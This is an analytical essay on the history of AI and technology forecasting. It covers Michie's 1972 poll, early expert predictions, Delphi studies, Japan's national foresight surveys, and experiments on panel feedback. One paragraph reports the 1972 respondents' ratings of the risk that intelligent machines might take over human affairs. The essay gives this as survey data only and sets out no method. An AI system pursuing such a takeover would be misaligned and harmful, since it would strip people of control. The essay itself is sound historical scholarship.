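In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence estimated how long it would take for computing systems to show intelligence at the adult human level. The British AI researcher Donald Michie published their answers in 1973, although it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself, according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*. The survey had one round, and the scientists chose from a few options.

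Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for the grant-making Open Philanthropy Project, gives the results as follows:

| Time until human-level intelligence | Latest year | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 1992 | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 2022 | 32% |
| More than 50 years | None | 42% |

The shares add up to 101%, presumably because of rounding. The median answer was fifty years, but the median scientist did not necessarily expect human-level AI in 2022. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that there appear to have been only five options, so people who expected it in 35 years may have rounded up to fifty. If the real estimates of those who chose fifty years were spread evenly between 20 and 50 years, the median would be 20 + 30 × (50 − 27)/32, or about 42 years, which would put it around 2014. Letting people write in a year would have avoided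 this ambiguity.

The scientists who expected human-level AI within twenty years were wrong. Grace wrote in 2015 that almost three quarters of the forecasts had not yet failed. The fifty years have since passed too, and at the end of 2022 few people would have said that any computer had the full intelligence of an adult human. By that judgment, every forecast was too early except those of the 42% who expected it to take more than fifty years.

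The four products in the Delphi study that came 30 to 40 years late arrived between the mid-2010s and the early 2020s, close to the poll's median date for human-level intelligence. A tutor nearly as good as a human teacher may require much of the general ability that scientists in the same field put decades away when asked directly. Two small exercises cannot establish this, and the match in dates could be a coincidence. But a forecaster in 1973 could have asked which products depended on general intelligence and given them later dates.

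The poll also asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of the computer scientists who answered this question in 1972 thought the risk was "negligible". Most of the others called it "substantial", and a few "overwhelming". These words don't correspond to fixed probabilities, so the results are hard to compare with modern estimates. Most of those polled also expected success in machine intelligence to enhance human intellectual and cultural life. This is consistent with seeing a serious risk of takeover, since someone can expect a good outcome and still think a bad one is possible.

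### How one poll became two

Firschein and colleagues reprinted the poll's results in their 1973 paper, in a table that Muehlhauser considers more readable than Michie's own presentation. The reprint seems to have caused a mistake decades later in a dataset of AI predictions held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. The dataset had one entry for Michie's poll and another for a survey attributed to Firschein and Coles. Grace concluded that the second entry was an accidental duplicate. Somebody had apparently found the table in the 1973 paper and assumed that Firschein and colleagues had collected the answers.

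The error makes it look as if two independent surveys had reached the same result. It may also lead people to credit the forecast to a Delphi panel, although the scientists in Michie's poll received no feedback. Early predictions are scarce, so even one false entry matters. Apart from Michie's poll, the dataset appeared to contain 12 predictions from before 1980 but had only 11.

### Were early experts uniformly overoptimistic?

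Some of AI's founders were too optimistic. In 1957, Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take about twenty years. In 1962, he guessed that machines would set off explosive progress in science in 1978. By 1970, he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than he had guessed eight years before. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

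Muehlhauser traced many such predictions to their original sources and found that people often exaggerate them. In 1960, for example, Simon wrote that machines would be capable within twenty years of doing any work a man can do. He was discussing comparative advantage, and expected people to keep jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. It is therefore unclear how general he thought the machines would be, although his prediction sounds like a forecast of human-level AI when read alone.

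In a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as making a more extreme prediction, that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in "three to eight years". Minsky vehemently denied it. Another researcher, Bert Raphael, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. The article also misspells the name of the robot it is about and calls Alan Turing "Ronald", which makes Minsky's denial easier to believe.

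Even accurate quotations do not show what most researchers believed. *How we're predicting AI–or failing to* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2015; first appeared in 2012) took a broader approach, analysing 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. It reported that expert predictions contradict each other considerably and are indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and from past predictions that had failed. If these findings were right, they would be a strong reason to disregard expert forecasts of AI.

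The comparison with non-experts was wrong. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the mistake to an error in building and interpreting a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Correcting the mistake does not show that experts forecast better than non-experts, so their relative accuracy remains an open question.

The comparison with failed predictions is weak evidence about early optimism. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that comparing failed predictions with all predictions is different from comparing old predictions with new ones. If one scientist in 1972 had predicted human-level AI by 1992 and another had predicted it by 2050, the first forecast would have failed by 2012, but the second could not have failed yet. A set of failed predictions therefore leaves out the most cautious early forecasters, and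 anyone who looks only at that set will always conclude that early experts were too optimistic.

Michie's poll is much better evidence of ordinary opinion in the field. It has 63 respondents by Grace's count, several times the number of other early predictions in MIRI's dataset. The others are public statements, which tend to be more optimistic than survey answers. The poll's median wait was fifty years, longer than the thirty to forty years in almost every later survey Grace knew of in 2015. On this evidence, the claim that predictions were uniformly overoptimistic is false.

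However, we cannot infer from the poll what most researchers thought in 1960. By 1972, they had seen 16 years of slow progress since the Dartmouth conference that launched the field. In 1966, an advisory committee had reported no immediate prospect of machine translation of general scientific text, and the US government cancelled its funding for translation projects. Muehlhauser places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973 and knows of no survey of experts from before 1972. Researchers may well have been more optimistic in the early years.

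AI had sceptics and cautious forecasters even then. In 1960, the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own until 1980. He expected people and computers to work in partnership for about 15 years before that, but allowed that the period might last 10 years or 500. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of AI among its five case studies. Muehlhauser considers Dreyfus the most substantive early critic, and guesses that he would have found Dreyfus persuasive at the time.

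### What computer users and production engineers expected

Computing forecasts were common in this period. In a survey of literature mainly from 1968 to 1973, the National Bureau of Standards selected over 100 references on technological forecasting for information processing. Two Delphi studies from these years show what people outside AI research expected machines to do.

GUIDE, an association of organisations that used IBM computers, ran a forecasting study with IBM around 1970. Wylie's *GUIDE/IBM Study of Advanced Applications* describes four questionnaires sent to a panel drawn from GUIDE's members and IBM's staff. The panel suggested 134 new applications and took 108 of the more important ones through the whole process. Most had little to do with machine intelligence. Sixty-four needed large databases, 52 needed many terminals, and 29 involved sensing the environment or controlling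 something in it.

The organisers asked panellists to consider what users would want to do, "independent of technological constraints". This approach suits a company planning its products, but it is a poor way to predict when researchers will solve a difficult problem. It may explain why Wylie's picture of 1985 includes factory robots with the sensing and manipulating abilities of humans and computers capable of creative engineering design. He was highly confident in the panel's figures because the experts had exchanged opinions over several rounds, but such exchanges do not guarantee accuracy.

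Wylie's descriptions also vary in strength. A few pages after describing robots with human abilities, he describes ones that could perform "many of" a human's sensing and manipulating operations. A scorer would have to reject the first version but could give the second some credit, because by 1985 a few factory robots used cameras to find and handle parts. The engineering forecast was a similar near miss. In the 1980s, the Digital Equipment Corporation used a program called R1 to help configure computer orders, which saved it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. R1 did engineering work, but it combined existing parts according to rules and did not invent new products.

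The other study surveyed production engineers for the International Institution for Production Engineering Research (CIRP). M. E. Merchant reported it in a paper dated 1971 in the reference list of *Nel/mtira Technological Forecast for the Computer Control of Machine Tools*. According to a later summary quoted in *A 1975 Technology Forecast* (Baudin, 2020), the panel reached good consensus on 94 events, 24 of which pointed strongly to a fully automatic factory well before the end of the century.

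The table gives some of the two panels' forecasts, with judgments of the outcomes.

| Panel | Forecast | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUIDE/IBM | Home terminals in one family in a hundred | 1985 | Early, if a home computer counts |
| GUIDE/IBM | "Cashless/Checkless Society" in 20% of metropolitan areas | 1985 | Late, and cash survived |
| GUIDE/IBM | Factory robots with human sensing and manipulation | 1985 | Not met |
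| GUIDE/IBM | Creative engineering design by computer | 1985 | 2020s at the earliest |
| CIRP | Software in wide use that automates and optimises every step in making a part | 1980 | Not met |
| CIRP | Complete plants automated and optimised under a central computer | 1985 | Not met in this form |
| CIRP | More than half of new machine tools built into automatic systems run by a central computer | 1990 | Not met |

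The one development that arrived early depended on cheaper hardware. About one American household in 12 had a computer by 1984, well above the panel's one in a hundred, but most of these machines were not connected to anything. Wylie had pictured a terminal on a two-way cable television network, with services such as home banking, shopping and news. By that definition, the United States was late. France came closer, as its telephone service had distributed more than a million Minitel terminals by the end of 1985. Services that moved records between computers generally arrived, some a decade or two late, and people had to change their habits as well as their equipment.

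The automatic factory never arrived in the form the production engineers described. Some plants now run for long periods with hardly any workers, but the panel had also specified that a central computer would control everything. Baudin points out that minicomputers and small programmable controllers were already replacing mainframes in industrial control when Merchant published his 1975 summary. The panel's forecast about the layout of computer systems was therefore going out of date before its forecast about automation could be tested.

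## National foresight programmes and their AI predictions

National foresight programmes are government-sponsored forecasts of science and technology, often large Delphi studies repeated every few years. In the best-known programme, Japan's government has surveyed large numbers of experts about every five years since 1971, asking when particular advances will arrive. The series has run long enough to show whether the forecast dates got any closer as the years passed, and evaluators have checked thousands of its forecasts.

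### How the Japanese surveys work

The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), a government research institute, has run the surveys since the fifth, published in 1992. According to Yokoo's (2011) review for the institute, *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, the first survey had 644 topics and 2,482 replies, and the fifth had 1,149 topics and 2,385 replies. Other literature on the subject calls these topics "milestones".

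Committees choose the topics for NISTEP's surveys. The 11th survey, in 2019, had a central committee of 11 people and seven specialist committees with a combined 74 members. They started from the previous survey's topics, added material from research grants, press releases and workshops with learned societies, and settled on 702 topics.

The experts answer in two rounds. In the 11th survey, 6,697 people answered the first round and 5,352 the second, according to NISTEP's preliminary results, *第11回科学技術予測調査 デルファイ調査結果速報* (2019). For the 12th survey, NISTEP invited only first-round respondents to the second round, so newcomers could not shift the median as they could at RAND. The median could still shift when people dropped out, as a fifth of the first-round respondents did in the 2019 survey.

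NISTEP's *第12回科学技術予測調査（デルファイ調査・第１回アンケート）へのご協力のお願い* (2024), the invitation to the 12th survey, says that experts will judge each topic's importance, Japan's standing relative to other countries, the expected date, and what Japan should tackle first to make it happen. Respondents in the Japanese surveys have also rated their own knowledge of the topics. Recent editions separate the year in which a technology will exist from the year in which society will use it, much as the 1973 study of AI products separated prototypes from commercial versions. Respondents to the ninth survey expected a drug that stops cancers from spreading to exist by 2023, but did not expect general clinical use until 2032.

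Answers change between rounds. Yokoo and Koshiba's *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* found that, in the tenth survey, the forecast dates for about a fifth of the topics became two or three years later, and the spread of dates narrowed for about half.

Other governments took up the idea in the 1990s. Germany's 1993 Delphi largely put the questions from Japan's fifth survey to German experts, and NISTEP (1994) reported on the two surveys together. A presentation by Okamura of NISTEP, *個々人の多様な価値観に基づく「ありたい」未来像の共創* (岡村, 2024), also lists early exercises in South Korea, the United Kingdom and France. According to Yokoo, however, only Japan had run such surveys without a break. That continuity makes Japan the best case for comparing old forecasts with later events.

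### AI topics since 1987

NISTEP keeps a searchable database of roughly 10,000 topics from all 12 surveys. Two of its researchers, Kishimoto and Tomizawa, searched it for "AI" and the Japanese term for artificial intelligence. They report 122 matches, none from the first three surveys (岸本 and 富澤, 2025, *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*).

| Survey | 1987 | 1992 | 1997 | 2001 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2019 | 2025 |
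|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics that mention AI | 13 | 14 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 29 | 44 |

Kishimoto and Tomizawa connect the two peaks with the AI booms that began around 1980 and 2010, allowing a few years for the committees to write the topics. The committees apparently asked about AI when it was already fashionable. The survey with no matches came out in 2010, two years before a neural network's success in an image-recognition contest set off the deep learning boom, so its list of topics would have given a government no warning of that boom.

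The count exaggerates the dip because it misses topics that describe an AI system without using the term. The ninth survey has no matches, yet it asked about automated driving as a way to make better use of expressways. NISTEP's *ICT・アナリティクス分野の調査結果*, the tenth survey's report on information technology, lists in its contents one subfield for AI and another for vision and language processing. Subfields in that survey had about ten topics each, but the search found only six matches in the whole survey.

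Some of the ideas have lasted for decades under different descriptions:

| Subject | Earlier surveys | Later surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | Workstation that stands in for a secretary (1987, 1992) | System that replaces secretarial work (2019) |
| Teaching | Tutor with an experienced teacher's knowledge (1987, 1992) | AI that teaches foreign languages (2015) |
| Conversation and feeling | Chip that understands emotions (1997, 2001, 2005) | AI that understands what people say and joins in (2015) |
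| Farm robots | Remote-controlled robots (1992, 1997, 2001) | Robots to relieve the shortage of farm workers (2019) |
| Human-like reasoning | AI that mimics the brain's thought processes (1987, 1992) | General-purpose AI at or above the level of experts (2025) |

Respondents also rated AI topics as less important between the booms. The emotion-reading chip's importance score fell from 64 out of 100 in 1997 to 59 in 2001 and 49 in 2005. The score for the topic on mimicking thought fell from 77 in 1987 to 69 in 1992, and the topic did not appear in later surveys.

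The 12th survey, conducted in 2024 and looking ahead to 2055, has 44 matches among 836 topics (about 5%). General-purpose AI at or above the level of experts scored 79 for importance, and measures for dealing with a "singularity" in which AI surpasses humans scored 78. Another topic describes AI that forms a hypothesis and tests it by experiment. The highest-scoring AI topics are more practical, such as using AI to create jobs and halve working hours (86) and stopping the spread of false information (85). In 2019, the committees had asked about a society in which AI was so widespread that 30% of people of working age did not work, and respondents rated its importance at only 62.

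NISTEP published the general report on the 12th survey in March 2026. More than 4,700 experts took part in the Delphi, according to the science journalist 小岩井 (Koiwai, 2026). The five topics they rated most important concerned battery recycling, urban flooding, river embankments, protection against hacking, and weather forecasting, and AI was still not at the top of their list.

### Whether the dates receded

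The Japanese surveys repeated some topics, so they can be used to test the common joke that a technology is always twenty years away. Yokoo gives the successive forecast dates for several of these topics. The figures in brackets are the number of years from the survey to the forecast date.

| Survey | Traffic control for a whole city | Stopping cancers from spreading |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1983 (12) | Not listed |
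| 1977 | 1996 (19) | 1993 (16) |
| 1982 | 1997 (15) | 1999 or 2003 (17 or 21) |
| 1987 | 1998 (11) | 2002 or 2005 (15 or 18) |
| 1992 | 2003 (11) | 2007 or 2011 (15 or 19) |

The cancer topic has two dates in some years because it appeared in two fields. Its forecast date slipped by about 15 years over a 15-year period. Traffic control was forecast to be twelve years away in 1971 and eleven years away in 1992, but much further away in between. The organisers also kept changing the traffic topic. The 1982 version added cities of half a million people and required wide use, and it is the only version that the evaluators later judged partly realised. The ninth survey split the subject into smaller topics, including the one on automated driving.

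A date that recedes like this is not necessarily a mistake. Suppose experts believe that a cure depends on a discovery that has a 4% chance of happening in any given year, regardless of how long people have already waited. The 50% year is then always about 17 years ahead. There is also about a one in four chance that the cure will still be missing after 33 years, so a single topic whose date recedes from 1977 to 2010 is weak evidence about the experts' calibration. It would be more worrying if the dates for most topics receded. This explanation also seems to fit traffic control poorly, since that depended mostly on building a system and less on a lucky discovery.

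For AI, the evidence is thinner because few topics stayed unchanged for long. In 1992, the experts expected AI that mimics the brain's thought processes in 2017. The committees then dropped the topic, so there are no later forecasts to show whether the expected date receded. In 1977, the experts expected people to be able to program computers by voice by 1996. Evaluators in 2009 still classed this as unrealised and blamed a lack of demand. Programmers can now describe a program aloud and have an AI model write it, so the forecast was roughly 25 years too early, and the lack of demand was probably temporary.

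In 1992, the Japanese experts expected a direct interface between the brain and a computer in 2020, the same year that RAND's science panel had given in 1964 for brain-computer symbiosis. The Japanese evaluators judged their topic partly realised by the end of 2009. RAND's milestone was much harder because it also required extending a person's intelligence, and it has still not been met.

### What "70% realised" means

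NISTEP's most quoted result is that about 70% of the topics in the first five surveys had come true by the time of the ninth. The figure includes topics that were only partly realised. The breakdown for each survey after nearly twenty years, from 未来工学研究所's *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011), a study by Tokyo's Institute for Future Engineering, is less flattering:

| Survey | Judged in | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised | Topics expected soon |
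|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% | 24% |
| 1977 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% | 32% |
| 1982 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% | 27% |
| 1987 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% | 13% |
| 1992 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 2% |

Depending on how one treats partial successes, the success rate of the 1992 survey is therefore anywhere from 10% to 68%.

The share of fully realised topics fell with every survey, but this doesn't show that the experts were getting worse, because the later surveys had fewer easy topics. The share of topics that the experts had expected to be realised within about ten years, shown in the last column, had fallen almost to zero by 1992. The institute also points out that later surveys asked more often about scientific understanding or widespread use. Evaluators find it hard to say when something has become widespread, and tend to rate such topics as "partly" realised.

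The 12 expert panels that NISTEP had set up for the ninth survey judged the first five surveys. 横尾 (2010), *過去の予測調査に挙げられた科学技術は実現したのか*, the Japanese version of Yokoo's review, says that the panels decided by discussion among themselves. They chose "partly realised" if some of a topic's contents had come about, or if it had come about on one reading but not on another, so a topic could count as a success because it was ambiguous. The panels were also part of the programme they were judging, though there is no sign that they tried to make it look good.

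The topic on mimicking the brain's thought processes shows how much room this left for interpretation. The panels judged it partly realised by the end of 2009, and so listed it among the topics that had arrived more than five years early. AI systems could then play chess and filter email, but they could hardly hold a conversation. One could defend the verdict by pointing to neural networks, which were loosely inspired by brain cells, but by that argument the topic was already partly realised when the committee wrote it.

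More seriously, the evaluators did not compare forecast dates with actual ones, because they often could not identify the year something had happened. A topic forecast for 1987 that arrived in 2008 counted as realised. The 70% figure therefore measures whether the committees picked things that could eventually be done, which is useful for planning research. It provides little evidence of whether the experts can distinguish developments ten years away from those thirty years away.

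According to Yokoo, a high share of information technology topics were fully realised, while transport and energy did badly. The early surveys described many services that people now get through the internet, such as worldwide hotel booking, which the 1971 survey expected by 1980. Topics that the experts had rated unimportant were generally less likely to come true, but some of those in information technology did.

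About 30% of the unrealised communications topics in the 1987 and 1992 surveys had failed for an unusual reason: a different technology had appeared. The 1992 survey forecast an international ISDN telephone network covering almost every country by 2004, but internet connections made it unnecessary. The 1987 survey forecast electronic newspapers, sent by satellite or ground broadcast, by 2001. The panels attributed that failure to low demand, yet millions of people were soon reading newspapers online. A forecast that specifies how a service will be delivered can fail even if the service arrives on time by other means.

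*未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2023), by the Institute for Future Engineering (未来工学研究所), describes a later and more systematic evaluation of 1,596 topics for NISTEP. Most came from the sixth and seventh surveys, of 1997 and 2001, and 147 came from the fifth, where earlier evaluators had classed them as unrealised. The institute first looked for press releases and news reports. Where objective evidence was lacking, it sent an online questionnaire to NISTEP's network of experts. People with experience of foresight work then checked the verdicts and settled the remaining cases. The institute again found that about 70% of topics were fully or partly realised. A topic could count as partly realised if its definition was unclear but it had come true to some extent, so the earlier ambiguity remained despite the better evidence.

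### Who counts as an expert

For its 11th survey, NISTEP approached about 2,000 people in its own network and about 80 cooperating bodies, such as learned societies, and then researchers more generally. An expert on batteries may know nothing about machine reasoning, so organisers need to find out which subjects each respondent knows, and the easiest way is to ask them.

The 1973 study of AI products found self-ratings nearly useless. In *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, the economist Gunther Tichy drew on the German Delphi of 1993 and the Austrian one of 1998 and concluded that self-rating is an appropriate way to select experts, but that those who rate themselves highest tend to be too optimistic. The two findings may be compatible, because the 1973 panellists were all AI experts and differed little in expertise, whereas a national survey includes people who barely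 know the subject.

The Austrian exercise ran from 1996 to 1998, and its time horizon was usually 15 years. *Review and Analysis of National Foresight* (2003) describes two parallel Delphis, one on technology and one on society and culture, with seven fields each and about 250 experts on the panels. The survey was meant to find areas of Austrian research with lasting potential, which may have encouraged optimism among people who worked in those areas.

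Tichy argues that the bias arises because top experts are personally involved in the work and underestimate how hard it is to turn an idea into a product and get people to use it. The second reason fits the spoken order taker of the 1973 study, which reached the laboratory on time but the public much later. But most of the Austrian survey's 15-year forecast period still lay ahead when Tichy wrote, so he could not have checked most of its forecasts against events, and a gap between specialists and everyone else does not by itself show which group is wrong.

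Specialists are worth consulting because they know which obstacles are serious and may hear of a breakthrough before anyone else. The sixth Japanese survey asked when it would be possible to clone livestock from body cells, and the median answer was 2015. The survey closed just before February 1997, when scientists in Scotland announced that they had already cloned Dolly the sheep this way. Any panellist who knew how that work was going would have been outvoted. Yokoo acknowledges this weakness, which affects any forecast that reports only a median. Respondents were also too pessimistic about other biology. In the 1992 survey, they dated 46 life-science topics to 2010 or later, and the evaluators judged 29 of these at least partly realised by the end of 2009. By the same generous standard, only one or two such topics in energy and in space arrived early.

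The direction of the error therefore seems to depend on the field, so there is reason not to correct every specialist's date by the same number of years. Organisers could instead publish the specialists' median next to everyone else's to show the gap. Forecasting tournaments have since similarly compared AI experts with superforecasters, people selected for their record on short-range questions.

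Specialists may also want the thing they are forecasting. *Desirability bias in foresight* analysed six Delphi studies and found that participants consistently rated desirable events as more probable than neutral ones, and undesirable events as less probable. Feedback over several rounds reduced the bias but did not always remove it. If nearly everyone on a panel wants the same outcome, the panel may have nobody to argue the other side. Specialists in a national survey are also tempted to give high importance scores and encouraging dates because these could help bring in money for their field.

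### Foresight as coordination

Defenders of these surveys reply that prediction is only part of the purpose. NISTEP's *第12回科学技術予測調査の概要* (2024), a set of slides on the 12th survey, says the survey should supply evidence for the government's science plans and give ministries, funders, universities and companies a common basis for discussing the future. The slides also express the hope that companies and universities will use the results in their own research plans. Japan SPOTLIGHT (2015) traces a change in the programme to the mid-1990s, when it was becoming harder to tell what society wanted from new technology. Until the sixth survey, in 1997, the programme consisted of the Delphi alone. Later editions added scenarios and workshops on the kind of society people would like.

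On this view, a list of 836 topics can be valuable even if the dates are poor. A ministry can learn from it which problems researchers consider urgent and whether they think funding, regulation or missing knowledge is delaying solutions. The list may also help a battery laboratory and a car company plan for the same decade. Even a wrong date might help if an early forecast attracts the researchers who then solve the problem.

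Evidence that the surveys do coordinate research is harder to find. In *Perceptions of Domain Experts on Impact of Foresight on Policy-Making*, Yoda (2012) interviewed and surveyed experts who had taken part in five Japanese exercises between 1996 and 2007 about how they saw the effect on policy. Participants can say whether the exercise seemed worthwhile, but they may not know what a ministry would have funded without it. A stronger test would compare the budgets of highly rated topics with those of similar topics that the committees left out.

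Coordination also requires roughly accurate dates. A ministry that expects an AI system in five years will pay for trials and training, while one that expects it in thirty will pay for basic research. An error of twenty years would send the money to the wrong people, even if everyone agreed on the plan.

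## Whether feedback makes a panel more accurate or only more agreed

Defenders of Delphi make two claims that are easy to confuse: that panellists' answers move closer together over the rounds, and that the panel's last answer is nearer the truth than its first. RAND's forecast for the IQ-test machine supports only the first claim. In the last round, the panel's range narrowed, but its median moved further from the mid-2020s, when machines seem to have reached the milestone.

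One item is weak evidence about whether feedback improves accuracy, especially when its wording and the panel's membership both changed. Experiments can provide stronger evidence because an experimenter can choose questions with known answers and give feedback to only some groups.

### Why feedback might help

The argument for feedback has roughly these premises:

1. People's errors partly cancel, so the middle of a group's answers beats most of its members.
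2. When panellists see the group's answer, those who know more keep their estimates and those who know less move.
3. Since nobody knows who gave which answer, people move because of the evidence and not out of deference.

The premise that errors cancel is the safest. *The Delphi Method: An Experimental Study of Group Opinion* (Dalkey, 1969) gives a short proof for the median. If the true answer lies above the median, everyone who answered below the median, about half the group, is further from the truth than the median is. The same is true of those who answered above the median if the true answer lies below it. A decision-maker therefore does at least as well with the median as with an expert picked at random.

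Combining a panel's answers doesn't make the median accurate, because only the errors that differ between people can cancel. Suppose every panellist's date is wrong by a shared error *b* plus a personal error with standard deviation σ. If the personal errors are independent, the average of *n* answers is typically wrong by √(*b*² + σ²/*n*). With a shared error of ten years and a σ of 12, one expert is typically wrong by about 15.6 years and the average of twenty experts by about 10.4. Adding another thousand experts would still leave the error at about ten years. Feedback that only pulls the answers together makes σ look smaller but doesn't change *b*.

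The argument that panellists' errors cancel out supports a one-round survey just as strongly as a Delphi study. The case for further rounds depends on which panellists change their answers and why.

### Dalkey's almanac experiments

In 1968, Dalkey's team at RAND paid university students, in groups of 11 to 30, to answer questions from almanacs, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. The students didn't know the answers but knew enough to make an informed guess. In the standard task, they answered 20 questions, saw the group's median and quartiles, and answered again.

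The participants' answers converged, and the medians became somewhat more accurate. Across eleven groups, 89 medians improved, 51 got worse and 80 stayed the same, so 64% of those that changed improved. No group had more declines than gains, which would be unlikely by chance. But Dalkey did not find the size of the improvement very impressive, and concluded that the answers had converged too much for the accuracy gained.

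He explained part of the improvement by dividing the students into "holdouts", who kept their first estimates, and "swingers", who changed them. The holdouts had generally been more accurate in the first round, and the argument for feedback depends on this. In an invented example, the true answer is 100, three holdouts say 90, 100 and 110, and two swingers say 200 and 300. The mean is 160. If each swinger moves halfway towards it, to 180 and 230, the mean falls to 142, which is closer to the true answer even though the group has learned nothing about the subject except what the others think.

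The median in this example is 110 both times. It can only shift if somebody crosses it, so a simple drift towards the middle cannot explain why Dalkey's medians improved. He suspected that the second round brought out knowledge people had not used in the first. Students whose answers were further from the truth did tend to move more, even among those equally far from the median. However, how much students moved depended far more on their distance from the median than on their distance from the truth.

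Holdouts are less clearly the better-informed panellists when the forecast is about AI. A panellist might stick to a date out of knowledge, stubbornness or a stake in the field. If specialists tend to be too optimistic, a panel that drifts towards its most committed members could become less accurate. Students' confidence in their own answers was a poor guide to accuracy even on almanac questions. The correlation between the two ranged from 0.07 to 0.65 across groups, and the more confident students did no better as a subgroup than the whole group. A group's average confidence on a question was more useful, because it tended to be lower when the group's median answer was less accurate.

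People might also improve their answers by reconsidering them without feedback. In a 1967 talk, Dalkey described an experiment in which 11 people who simply reconsidered their answers to 20 questions ended up as accurate as 23 people who had seen feedback. His later experiments favored feedback. In two groups that reconsidered without it, 13 medians improved and 16 got worse, while in a group with feedback, eight improved and five got worse. These numbers are small, and when one of the first two groups then received feedback, as many of its medians got worse as improved. Experiments by other researchers in the 1980s, which Rowe and Wright review, found that feedback was no better than asking people to think again, or even worse.

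### Deference to a number

Anonymity stops panellists deferring to a famous colleague, but they can still defer to the median. In Dalkey's experiments, the chance that a student would change an answer rose almost linearly with its distance from the median, until the answer was quite far away. This may be sensible, since someone who has no idea how many telephones there are in Africa should probably give weight to twenty other guesses.

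Feedback can sway a panel even when it is false. *The Delphi Technique: A Case Study* (Cyphert and Gant, 1971) describes a Delphi study of goals for teacher education in which the organisers gave the panel false feedback. The panel had rated one goal well below average. After the organisers reported a high rating for it, the panel rated it well above average. People may be less sure of their judgements about values, as in this study, than about facts, but the result shows that organisers can create a consensus that differs from the panel's original view.

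Dalkey hoped to weaken the pull toward the group's answer by telling each person only how their own answer ranked, such as higher than 80% of the others, so that they had no number to aim for. *The Delphi Method, IV* (Dalkey, Brown and Cochran, 1970) found no improvement over the usual feedback of the median and quartiles.

Anonymous questionnaires still seem to do better than meetings. When Dalkey had ten graduate students answer some questions by questionnaire and others by discussion, the questionnaires gave the more accurate answer on 13 questions and the discussions on seven, a difference that could easily be chance. The result was clearer in Robert Campbell's doctoral experiment on business forecasting, which Dalkey summarises. Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 of 16 economic indices, and groups that chose their own methods were more accurate on two.

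Campbell then had all the groups discuss some of the indices face to face. The Delphi groups' answers got worse in seven of nine cases, while the informal groups' answers got better in six of nine. Discussion may therefore be no worse than other ways of sharing information, and may do harm mainly when people have already shared what they know.

### Can an almanac stand in for the future?

Somebody had already counted Africa's telephones, and each student might know something relevant, such as the continent's population or how few homes had a line. Combining what they knew could produce a decent estimate. In 1963, nobody knew when a machine would produce grammatical translations, and the panelists may not have known enough between them to work it out.

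Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, tried to narrow this gap. In May 1969, they asked 151 students, in eight groups, for forecasts one to six months ahead. The questions included how long the first American astronaut to leave the landing module would spend on the Moon's surface and how many votes Georges Pompidou would get in the French presidential election. They eventually found usable answers to 32 of the 40 questions.

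Feedback appeared to work at least as well as it had for almanac questions. Of the medians that changed, 76% became more accurate, against 60% in a comparable set of almanac experiments. But the improvement was tiny. In the groups that gave single estimates, the typical median was wrong by a factor of about 2.7 before feedback and 2.6 after it.

Agreement grew much faster than accuracy. Dalkey and Brown divided the error on each question by the standard deviation of the answers, so the ratio rises when a group's confidence grows faster than its accuracy. It rose on 29 of the 32 questions, typically by a factor of 1.8. If the error hardly changes, a rise of that size means the spread shrank to a little over half its original size. They called this "overconvergence". The ranges of answers in RAND's forecasting panels had narrowed by a similar amount, to about 5/8 of their original width, but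 nobody could measure those panels' errors at the time.

In the first round of the same experiment, before any feedback, groups disagreed more on the questions they got badly wrong, with a correlation of 0.63 between spread and error. Feedback then narrowed the spread far more than it reduced the error. This suggests judging how far to trust a Delphi forecast by its first-round range, which many published studies leave out.

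Forecasts a few months ahead are still an imperfect substitute for forecasts of AI. A student asked about road deaths over the Fourth of July weekend could start from the previous year's figure, but forecasters of human-level machine intelligence have no such figure. Two other experiments are relevant to this difference, but their results conflict. According to Rowe and Wright, Parenté and colleagues found that extra rounds improved forecasts of when an event would happen, but not of whether it would, which is encouraging for a method that produces dates. Brockhoff found that Delphi groups did better than discussion groups on almanac questions but worse on forecasts.

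Even near-term forecasts are awkward to score. The students' worst miss was on the number of new homes started in the United States in July 1969. The official answer was 1,356,000, close to a normal year's total at the time. That figure was probably an annual rate, in which case the students were much closer than their score suggests.

### Sackman's attack and the replies

Sackman, RAND's in-house critic of Delphi, thought such experiments could not justify the method. For *Delphi Critique*, he examined about 150 studies and compared usual practice with the American Psychological Association's standards for tests and questionnaires. He found that Delphi questions were vague and untested, that organisers chose experts in ways another researcher could not repeat, and that experts and laypeople usually gave indistinguishable answers. He regarded the consensus as "manipulated group suggestion"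 and objected that anonymity let panellists make snap judgments on complex issues without having to answer for them.

His complaint about wording is hard to dispute, since Gordon and Helmer had admitted that perhaps most of their questions were ambiguous. The overconvergence in RAND's own experiments also supports what he said about consensus. But his conclusion about results goes beyond his evidence. He had not surveyed Delphi's many applications comprehensively, and he conceded that he had suggested, but not proved, that most of their results were unreliable.

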